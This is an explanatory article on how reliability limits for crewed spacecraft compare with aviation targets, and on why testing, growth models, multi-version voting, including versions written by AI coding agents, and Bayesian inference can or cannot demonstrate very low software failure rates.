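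Early risk estimates for the Space Shuttle were far too low. NASA lost two Shuttles and their crews in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one loss per 68 flights. SpaceNews reports that models from the early years put the risk between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, but later analysis put it at about 1 in 12 for the first flights, roughly 40 to 400 times higher. By the Shuttle's retirement, the estimate was 1 in 90.

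NASA accepts more risk for the Moon. For the first two landings of its Artemis programme, it limits the risk to the crew to about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026). That leaves about 1 in 120 for the rest of the trip. The same article puts the risk for Apollo crews at 1 in 10. NASA could not rescue Artemis astronauts stranded on the Moon. The article covers a report that the inspector general completed before NASA reorganised the programme in February 2026. NASA now plans two landings for 2028.

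### Comparing a capsule with an airliner

NASA requires that a commercial capsule be able to stay at the station for 210 days, or 5,040 hours. Spread over that time, a 1 in 270 risk of losing the crew corresponds to

−ln(1 − 1/270) / 5,040 = 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or about seven in ten million. This is some 740 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. But the aviation figure covers one condition, and NASA's covers everything that could kill or disable a crew member. Aviation's target for all catastrophic system failures together is one in ten million hours, so the capsule's limit is only about seven times as high.

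Even that ratio makes spaceflight look safer than it is, because the capsule spends most of the 210 days attached to the station with its systems largely idle. If ascent and entry last about an hour in total, the limit of 1 in 500 for those phases is 20,000 times aviation's hourly total.

| Limit | Average per hour |
|---|---|
| One catastrophic condition in an airliner | 1 in a billion |
| All catastrophic system failures in an airliner | 1 in 10 million |
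| Loss of a capsule's crew, over 210 days | 7 in 10 million |
| Loss of a capsule's crew during ascent and entry, if these last one hour | 1 in 500 |

The causes also differ. Most of the capsule's risk comes from debris, while the aviation target covers only failures of the aircraft's own systems and excludes most accidents. NASA also counts the permanent disability of one astronaut, whereas the FAA's definition of a catastrophe involves multiple deaths.

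The people at risk also differ. Before the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon capsule, the astronauts Bob Behnken and Doug Hurley said they understood and accepted the risks of a new spacecraft, according to SpaceNews. Airline passengers know much less about their aircraft and have not agreed to join a test flight.

### What one software function might get

A capsule can have a relatively loose failure limit overall and still have a strict one for each of its functions. The NASA guide *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless et al., 2024) explains that the avionics (the flight computers, data networks and connections to sensors and thrusters) get a portion of the vehicle's reliability requirement, which designers then divide among smaller subsystems.

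If NASA divided the 1 in 270 risk equally among 100 failure conditions, as the European regulators did with theirs, each condition would be allowed a risk of 1 in 27,000 per mission. A function that runs for the full 210 days could then fail catastrophically about seven times in a billion hours, only seven times the aviation limit.

A function that runs for a short time gets a looser hourly limit, but the limit may still be hard for a learned component to meet. Suppose a neural network estimates the capsule's position once a second during a two-hour docking. If it is 99.9% accurate, about seven of its 7,200 estimates are wrong. To keep the risk below 1 in 27,000, the rest of the system would have to ensure that no more than one error in about 194,000 kills or injures the crew.

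The shares don't have to be equal. Designers could give docking a tenth of the total risk, which would allow one harmful error in about 19,000, but they would then have less risk left to allocate to debris, parachutes and engines.

### The failure-tolerance rule

In addition to using probabilities, NASA requires systems on crewed spacecraft to withstand at least one failure without a catastrophe, under a rule called *Single Failure Tolerance*. The rule exempts the main structure and the walls of pressure vessels, because a spacecraft cannot carry a second hull. Engineers control the risk of these parts failing with approved standards and extra strength. They can exempt other hazards in the same way if NASA's technical authorities agree.

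The Artemis lander that SpaceX is building shows the rule's effect. Astronauts reach its crew cabin, about 35 metres above the ground, by elevator. They have no other way in if the elevator fails, Spaceflight Now reports. SpaceX is giving the elevator redundant mechanisms, and NASA is working with the company on another way in.

Hodson and colleagues explain why NASA needs the failure-tolerance rule as well as a reliability requirement. With only a reliability requirement, a designer could claim that a part is so reliable that it needs no backup. The rule alone would allow a backup that hardly improves reliability. Their guide compares two models of a computer with one backup. If the backup takes over after every failure, the predicted reliability over a year is 62% higher than if some failures go undetected. A system may therefore need to tolerate more failures than the rule's minimum. Designers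 also cannot use an emergency system, such as a launch abort rocket, to meet the rule.

For example, a lander might carry three laser altimeters and use the middle of their three readings. If one altimeter is badly wrong, the middle reading still falls within the range of the other two. This protects against a broken altimeter but not against a software fault that all three share.

NASA applies the rule to both hardware and software, and it considers software that misbehaves as well as software that stops. It prefers designs that remain safe if every copy of a program fails at once, for instance because different software takes over or the crew can fly by hand. A spacecraft that can restart its software before any harm occurs also complies. In some mission phases, a failure would cause a catastrophe too quickly for either remedy, so the developer must ask NASA to accept the specific risk.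 Careful development can support that request but does not count as failure tolerance.

### Classes for software and uncrewed missions

Most spacecraft have no crew, so loss-of-crew limits do not apply to them. NASA and its European counterparts instead sort their software and missions into classes that determine how much care a project must take.

NASA (2022) divides its software into six classes:

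| Class | Software |
|---|---|
| A | Crewed space systems |
| B | Uncrewed space systems and large aircraft |
| C | Mission support, other aircraft and major research facilities |
| D | Basic science, engineering design and research |
| E | Design concepts, research and general-purpose software |
| F | Business and office computing |

The class determines which of NASA's software engineering rules a project must follow, but does not set a failure rate. One project can contain software of several classes. A chatbot that answers staff questions about travel expenses would belong in class F, while a similar neural network that helps steer a crewed capsule would belong in class A. NASA separately records whether software is safety-critical.

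NASA also uses the letters A to D for the payload risk classes it assigns to uncrewed spacecraft and instruments, based on how much risk it will accept given a mission's importance, cost and complexity. Class A is for missions such as the James Webb Space Telescope, whose loss would waste billions of dollars and many years of work. Class D covers cheaper missions, including many technology demonstrations, for which NASA accepts a considerable chance of failure. A mission's payload class can differ from its software class. The Webb telescope is a class A payload, but its flight software is in software class B because the telescope has no crew.

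European projects use the ECSS criticality categories, which rank software by the worst consequence its failure could have. Category A software can contribute to a catastrophe, such as a death. Category B software can cause the loss of a mission, category C software can seriously degrade a mission, and category D software can have only minor effects. They resemble the aviation scale but don't set failure probabilities. Because the categories depend on consequences, software on a robotic probe can be in a high category even though nobody is aboard.

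### Licences for commercial launches

The FAA's regulations for private rocket launches from the United States mainly protect people not involved in the flight. They allow at most 0.0001 expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public per launch, and no individual member of the public may face a risk above one in a million. The agency offers advice on the safety of people on board in its *Recommended Practices for Human Space Flight Occupant Safety* (2023).

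An unreliable rocket can meet these limits. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) gives an example requirement for flight safety software, which checks where a failing rocket would come down. The software must contain a boundary that limits the expected casualties from any foreseeable failure to 1 in 1,000. A rocket that fails on one launch in ten, with that many expected casualties per failure, would just meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 per launch. That failure rate might be ruinous for its owner and customers, but it need not prevent the company from getting a licence.

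The FAA considers probability when it assesses hardware risk, but for software it considers the program's role in causing or preventing a hazard. It grades launch software by how badly a hazard could hurt the public and how much control the software has over that hazard. Software has the most control if it acts by itself and nothing else can intervene, and the least if it sends no commands to hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information. A neural network that decides when to destroy an off-course rocket would be in the highest group, while one that labels launch photographs for a website would have practically no safety grade.

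### What a constellation operator can accept

Operators of large constellations, such as SpaceX's Starlink, can tolerate the loss of individual satellites because others provide the same service. Lumpe and Seidl write that most space standards were written for custom-built spacecraft, but constellation operators must balance qualification against the cost of mass-produced parts. They suggest borrowing from the car industry, which combines high production volumes with strict safety requirements.

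Suppose a company builds 1,000 satellites for $1 million each and expects 5% of them to fail early. Halving that share would save 25 satellites, worth $25 million, so the company could justify spending up to $25,000 more on each one. For a single $1 billion probe, halving a 5% risk of failure also saves $25 million on average, but the owner could spend all of it on one spacecraft. The owner may want to spend even more, because a replacement could take a decade and might miss a rare alignment of the planets.

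The constellation's advantage depends on its satellites failing separately. If the operator sends the same faulty software update to all 1,000, it could lose the whole service in a day. Dead satellites can also become debris that endangers other spacecraft, including crewed ones, so the operator cannot judge a failure only by the price of a replacement. Even if it accepts cheap cameras that often break, it may still need very reliable software to steer satellites and remove them from orbit.

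Reliability requirements in space therefore vary with what a system does, even aboard a single satellite. A neural network that deletes cloudy images can make about as many mistakes as a commercial product on the ground, provided it controls nothing else. A network that guides astronauts to a landing may have to meet a failure limit close to aviation's.

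## How much testing would it take to show a very low failure rate?

The most direct way to show that a system meets a reliability requirement is to run it and count its failures. This works well for a limit such as one failure in 1,000 trials, but for a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main shortcuts and concluded that none makes such a test practical for software that controls a vehicle in real time.

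### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

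p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it for n above 30. The paper was written for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

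The same formula works for failure rates if n is the number of hours.

| Limit to show with 95% confidence | Test needed, without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% of trials | 59 trials |
| 1 in 270 missions | 808 missions |
| 0.1% of trials | about 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

NASA would therefore have to fly 808 missions without losing a crew to confirm its loss-of-crew limit of 1 in 270 from flight results alone, whereas the entire Space Shuttle program flew 135 missions.

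Accepting less confidence helps little. At 90% confidence the 3 in the formula becomes 2.3, and even at 50% confidence it would take 79,000 years of testing to show a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

The bound is the highest failure probability that is still compatible with the test results. The system's true failure probability may be far lower or nearly that high. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain that if none of n patients has a certain reaction to a drug, it is still quite possible that three of the next n will.

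The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the testers notice every failure and that nobody changes the system during the test. It leaves out other evidence, such as experience with similar systems.

Testers can add up the hours of several units if the failure rate is constant. NASA (2023) describes a test in which 77 electronic parts from each of three production lots run for 1,000 hours without a failure. The total of 231,000 hours gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.3 failures in 100,000 hours. But a part that wears out after five years would still pass this test, and NASA warns that passing doesn't necessarily show that a part will last long enough in a particular use.

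### What one failure does to the count

If the system fails once during the test, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. (4.7 is the value of m that solves e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, where the left side is the chance of at most one failure when the average is m.) To show that the failure rate is below 5%, the testers need 93 trials instead of 59, and for 0.1% they need about 4,740 instead of 3,000. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, they need 540,000 years of testing. With two failures, the upper bound is about 6.3/n.

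Testers should decide before they start how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan a failure-free test but extend it to the longer length if they see one failure. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Life testing

In a life test, engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions and record when they fail. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. That is one failure per 10 billion hours, ten times stricter than aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition. They calculate how long engineers would wait, on average, for the first failure if the system just met this requirement.

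| Units on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A failure-free test under the rule of three would take three times as long, which is 342 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli write that fault-tolerant computer systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

Stopping at the first failure also makes a poor test. Suppose the engineers set the pass mark so that a system that just meets the requirement has only a 5% chance of being rejected. If they stop at the first failure, a system ten times worse than required still passes about 60% of the time, because a single failure can easily come late by chance. If they wait for three failures, it passes only about 1% of the time, but the average test is three times as long.

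Copies of software cost almost nothing, so the number of units matters less today if engineers are testing only a program. A million computers could run it for a combined 30 billion hours in about three and a half years. However, the test would need 30 billion hours of varied and realistic inputs, because engineers learn nothing new from repeating an input if the program always gives the same output for it. Most of those inputs would have to come from simulations, which may be wrong. The engineers would also need a reliable way to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

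### Reliability growth models

Developers usually repair a program when it fails a test. Strictly speaking, the repaired program is a new one, and the count of failure-free trials starts again at zero. Reliability growth models are meant to make use of the earlier data. They fit a curve to the failures found during testing and repair, then use it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version.

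*Duane plots*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes one such model. In 1964 J. T. Duane noticed that a product's average time between failures tends to follow a straight line when plotted against total test time on logarithmic scales. The slope is usually between 0.3 and 0.6. In NIST's example, a product fails eight times in 1,500 hours, the slope is 0.437, and the estimated time between failures at the end is 333 hours. With that slope, ten times as much testing makes the time between failures only 2.7 times as long. Even at a slope of 0.6, increasing it from 333 hours to a billion hours would take about 11 billion years of testing.

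Butler and Finelli apply a different growth model to six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In this model, each repair divides the failure probability by the same factor. For program A1, the best-fitting factor is 4.1.

| Bugs removed from A1 | Measured failure probability per input | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
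| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour mission allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, as calculated earlier. According to the model, A1 would reach that probability after the developers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure on only about one input in 10¹⁴, so at ten inputs a second they would need 340,000 years on average to find it. Across the six programs, finding the last bug they had to remove would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

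A growth model cannot avoid this problem, because the last bug developers have to find causes failures almost as rarely as the finished system is allowed to fail. For A1, the model shortens the average wait of 1.14 million years by a factor of only about three.

The model's projection for A1 is also optimistic. It is based on each repair reducing the failure probability by about three-quarters, but the last three repairs reduced the measured probability by about a third each, on average. NIST advises checking reliability models carefully because engineers often use them to project far beyond their data. The projection here spans eleven powers of ten and uses six measurements.

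### Several versions that vote

A system of three computers that vote on each output can keep working if one breaks down. Multi-version programming, also called N-version programming, applies this idea to design faults. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs process each input, and the system uses the majority output.

Let p be the chance that one version fails on a single run. If three versions fail independently, each of the three possible pairs fails together with probability p². Adding these up counts the case where all three fail three times, so the chance that at least two fail is

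3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million, this is three in a trillion. At one run per second, or 3,600 an hour, the system's failure rate is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 100 million hours.

This would greatly reduce the testing needed. By the rule of three, each version needs three million failure-free runs to show that p is at most one in a million, which takes 35 days at one run per second. Showing the resulting system failure rate directly would take about 32,000 years at the same speed.

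The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero, if the versions never fail on the same input, to about 0.5%, if their failures overlap as much as possible. The upper figure is half a million times the calculated one. The failure probabilities of the individual versions aren't enough to determine where in this range the system lies. Butler and Finelli give a rougher upper limit of about 1%.

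Engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail together. The probability of this can be written as

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + excess

where the excess is zero if versions A and B fail independently. Any joint failure of two versions makes the system of three fail. To show that the system's failure probability is below one in a billion, the engineers therefore have to show that each joint failure probability is below one in a billion too, and this takes as much testing as the original problem.

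Butler and Finelli show how a feasible test could mislead engineers. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, there would be about three joint failures in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, over 300 times higher, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing none, and the engineers might take this as evidence of independence.

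Experiments can therefore disprove independence in programs that fail fairly often, but they cannot confirm it in programs that almost never fail. A more complicated model of how failures overlap would not help, because researchers would also have to check it at very low failure rates.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence used programs that failed often enough to study. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which took simulated radar data and output whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

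Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. The difference between the expected and actual counts was 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson easily rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

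About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. In the first analysis, all the shared faults occurred at both universities, so contact between classmates cannot explain them.

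Voting still reduced failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson give an average failure probability of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three that vote, an improvement of about 18 times. The failure counts of the 27 versions imply that if the versions had failed independently, the probability with voting would have been about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600 times.

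They wrote the reply because Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of multi-version programming, and several of his former students had attacked the experiment. The critics argued that its student programmers had followed no rigorous development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced very few identical faults.

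Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were published. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. None of the UCLA experiments had tested independence statistically. The latest one also used a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving the programmers less room to differ.

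A NASA experiment supports their main result. In it, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues had 60 programmers at four universities produce 20 versions of an aerospace program. According to the reply, these versions did not fail independently either, although one of the critics had worked on the project and its development method was close to UCLA's. Voting among three versions reduced the average failure probability from 0.006 to 0.0002.

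The critics were right that students and short programs may not represent industry, and Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their result applies to one application. They claimed that calculations that assume independence can be far too optimistic, not that multi-version programming is useless. How much reliability it adds is harder to settle, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still describe the correlation between faults as a matter of debate.

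A system can also use several versions to detect errors instead of outvoting them. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, in which two different programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If the programs disagree by too much for too long, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land safely. This works even if nobody knows which program is wrong, but it misses any error that both programs make.

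### Do AI coding agents make different mistakes?

Cost used to limit multi-version programming because three versions take about three times the work of one, but AI models can now write many versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 AI models, each writing the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those did not fail on any of a million inputs.

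The remaining 21 versions often failed on the same inputs. Two or more failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had the same fault. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form an obtuse triangle. Changing the AI model or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures.

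Voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times. The other versions averaged 173 failures each.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve AI models, mostly small or older ones, on 224 programming problems. Voting among three versions of a program achieved 43% of the improvement it would have given if the versions had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. The most reliable pair of models did slightly worse than the better of the two alone.

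The versions' failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. This is worrying for very reliable systems, because their remaining failures are likely to come from unusual inputs. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but their joint failures will also be rarer and so harder to measure.

### Systems that rarely have to decide

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A very low failure rate can be tested if a system receives inputs rarely in use and can process them quickly in a test. If it receives K inputs an hour during a mission of t hours, may fail with probability P, and needs a time R to test each input, the average wait for one failure is about

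R × K × t / P

With a tenth of a second per test and a one-in-a-billion limit for ten hours, the waits are as follows.

| Inputs in real use | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Engineers cannot choose K freely, because a flight control program needs about ten inputs a second to keep an aircraft stable. Systems with fewer inputs tend to do more work on each, which makes R longer. Checking an answer can also take longer than producing it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), an earlier version of their paper, gives the example of a program that gets one input a minute and runs a thousand times faster in tests. With A1's growth curve and a limit of one failure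 in a billion hours, finding the last bug would still take 42 years.

In some fast systems, only a fraction of the inputs may matter for testing. Knight and Leveson point out that successive radar scans are usually almost identical. A program that runs once a second would process a million inputs in 12 days, but if something unusual appears every ten minutes, their million test cases represent about 20 years of use. This way of counting assumes that the program fails only on unusual inputs. Tests chosen on that basis would miss a fault that builds up slowly, such as a rounding error that grows with every scan.

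On a spacecraft, the exception applies to decisions made once or a few times, such as choosing a landing site, starting an engine burn or moving out of the way of debris. It does not apply to the software that keeps the vehicle pointed in the right direction, which runs many times a second for years. The limit for these rare decisions may also be much looser than one in a billion. Showing that a system meets the limit of 1 in 27,000 from the earlier capsule example requires about 81,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes ten seconds, one computer could run them all in about nine days.

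This approach can also work for a two-hour docking, even though the software handles thousands of inputs, if each trial is a complete docking. Simulating 81,000 dockings in real time would take one computer 18 years, but 1,000 computers could finish in a week.

These trials count only if they are realistic and independent. A thousand pictures of one crater under different lighting test only one landing site, and an error in the simulated terrain could affect every trial. Testers also need to know the right answer for each trial. If they wrongly label one site in 1,000 as safe or unsafe, 81,000 trials will contain about 81 wrong labels, while a system at the limit would make only about three fatal choices.

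## What other evidence can support a claim of very high reliability?

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. A skilled team may have written the software, similar programs may have worked for years, and analysts may have checked parts of the code. Some systems also have a long record of real use, and testers can use simulators to concentrate on the rare situations most likely to cause a failure. Such evidence can greatly shorten the testing required to support a reliability claim, but only if someone can justify the assumptions behind it.

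### How much a prior belief can add

Bayesian inference combines earlier evidence with test results. The assessor first states a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. After the test, they multiply each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the observed results, then rescale the products so they add up to one.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that testing without failures supports only modest reliability claims unless the assessor has a strong prior. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + x) chance of running another x hours without failing. Its chance of running as long again is therefore only about even. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, but only a one-in-a-million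 chance of running for a billion hours.

Suppose instead that the assessor is 90% sure that a program fails once in a billion hours, and thinks it otherwise fails once in 100,000 hours. After 10,000 hours without a failure, their confidence in the better rate rises only to 90.9%, because the worse program would pass the same test about 90% of the time. If the alternative were one failure in 1,000 hours, the test would raise their confidence to 99.9995%. Testing can quickly rule out a bad program, but it provides little evidence that a good program is an excellent one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a claim of reliability over a period much longer than the test has to rest mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand.

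### Conservative Bayesian inference

A complete prior distribution is hard to justify. An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a failure probability is below one in a million, yet have no idea how to spread the other 10% over the higher values. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates with the least favourable prior consistent with them.

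Let X be the system's unknown failure probability per trial. The assessor wants to show that X is at most p, and the evidence supports a confidence θ that X is at most some stricter value ε. Many priors fit this statement. The worst one puts all of θ exactly at ε, because among the good systems, the one that only just qualifies is least likely to pass the test. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because among the inadequate systems, the one that only just falls short is most likely to pass. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that X is at most p is therefore at least

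θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the earlier capsule example, a docking could have a failure probability of at most 1 in 27,000. Let p be this limit, let ε be one in a million, and suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that X is at most 1 in a million | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 143,000 |
| 50% | 82,000 |
| 90% | 21,000 |
| 94% | 5,400 |
| 95% | none |

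A prior confidence of 50% requires about as much testing as the rule of three. A confidence of 90% cuts the testing by three-quarters, but the assessor then has to justify being 90% sure that the system meets a standard 37 times stricter than the requirement. In the last row, the test adds nothing to the prior.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. The method could reduce road testing to a feasible amount, but only if the assessor already has fairly high confidence in the car. Such confidence is hard to justify for a system that depends on machine learning, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The paper suggests adding simpler safety subsystems that do not rely on the learned component, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods and so justify a stronger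 prior.

### From a confidence limit to a prediction

A confidence limit does not give the chance that a system will work throughout its life. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a reactor protection system that is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. If the assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands give 99% confidence in that limit. But the remaining 1% covers every failure probability from one in 1,000 up to certain failure. An owner who wants the chance of getting through next year's demands without a failure has to calculate it directly.

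*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst case for such predictions and compares the uniform prior with the least favourable prior for three claims.

| Claim about future demands | Failure-free demands needed, uniform prior | Worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 99% chance that the next 46 succeed | 4,602 | 46,861 |
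| 90% chance that the next 500 succeed | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| 82% chance that the next 1,000 succeed | 4,602 | 51,882 |

The figures in the last column assume independent demands and an assessor with almost no favourable evidence, who gives only a one in 10,000 chance that the failure probability is below one in 10,000. By the paper's formula, the worst prior for the first claim puts nearly all the remaining belief on a failure probability of about one in 4,200. A system with that failure probability would complete 46,861 demands without failing only about 1.5 times in 100,000. It is still the most likely value after the test, because the assessor gave so little probability to anything lower.

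The claims are also modest, since a 99% chance of handling 46 demands without a failure corresponds to about one failure in 4,600 demands, far from the limits for crewed spacecraft. The calculation shows what a test can support when there is little other evidence, and the tenfold difference between the columns shows how strong the implicit assumptions in a uniform prior are.

Evidence that a program may have no faults is much more powerful. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program cannot fail under the stated conditions, and has no opinion about how likely it is to fail otherwise. By the same paper's formula, about 1,060 failure-free trials bring the chance of a failure on the next trial below 1 in 27,000, even with the worst prior. This is the relevant probability for a manoeuvre that a spacecraft makes only once.

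The result depends on the 90% confidence that the program has no faults, which must come from something other than the trials, such as a mathematical analysis of the code. A single failure would prove that the program has a fault, and with the worst prior, the assessor would then have no grounds to expect any future success. Assessors can hardly claim that an image classifier is free of faults, since even the best pedestrian detectors make some errors.

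### What a failure does to the evidence

Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the count at zero after each repair can be too lenient, because it ignores the failed test as evidence that the system may be unreliable.

Their own rule counts every demand since testing began and assumes that the repair has not changed the reliability. The reactor system needs 6,635 demands in total if it fails once and 8,402 if it fails twice. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, it must then handle another 5,635 without a failure, more than the 4,602 of the original test. If it fails on the last demand of that test, it must handle another 2,033. The rule does not account for a repair that introduces a worse fault.

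The type of failure can matter even more than the number of failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, and company records may show that it failed without showing how. An assessor starts 90% sure that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a looser limit on its error rate.

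Ignoring the types of error makes no difference until the monitor fails. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who takes both types into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence. An assessor who ignores the types calculates that about a thousandth as many are enough.

Even 10 trillion is enough only if the assessor had evidence that neither type of error could be arbitrarily rare. Without that evidence, the worst prior includes the belief that a good monitor almost never makes the type of error that has just occurred. One such error is then overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad, and no amount of later success restores confidence. To stay cautious when records are incomplete, the paper recommends calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

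Salako and Muhammad also examine the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor has some doubt about it, confidence rises at first as failure-free operation continues, but eventually falls. A very long run of successes may mean that the system is good or that conditions have been easy for a long time.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Operators of many systems can collect evidence in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this "confidence bootstrapping", and Salako and Muhammad describe it as a way to introduce driverless cars. The operator starts with a small amount of driving, calculates a conservative upper bound on the risk over a limited future period, and expands only as far as that bound allows. Each period of safe driving then supports a larger expansion.

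Suppose again that the assessor is 90% sure that a system cannot fail in its stated conditions and assumes the worst about the other 10%. Before any operation, the chance of a failure may be as high as 10%. After some safe operation, the upper limits on that chance are as follows.

| Further operation, relative to safe operation so far | Highest chance of a failure |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 0.4% |
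| As much again | 2.6% |
| Ten times as much | 7.3% |

An operator who expands in small steps therefore takes little risk at each step. The first step is the most dangerous, so it needs other protection, such as a human driver ready to take over. The limits also hold only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. A year of safe driving in sunny suburbs supports more driving there, but is much weaker evidence of safety in a city in winter.

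### What driverless fleets have shown

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study at the research organisation RAND is the classic calculation of how many miles a driverless car would have to drive to show a given reliability. It used classical statistics, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes the average human driver's rate of fatal failures as one in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a driverless car is at least that safe would take 300 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need almost 14 years to cover that distance.

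Commercial fleets have now driven nearly that distance, which looked impractical in 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from the differences Waymo published.

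| Severity | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

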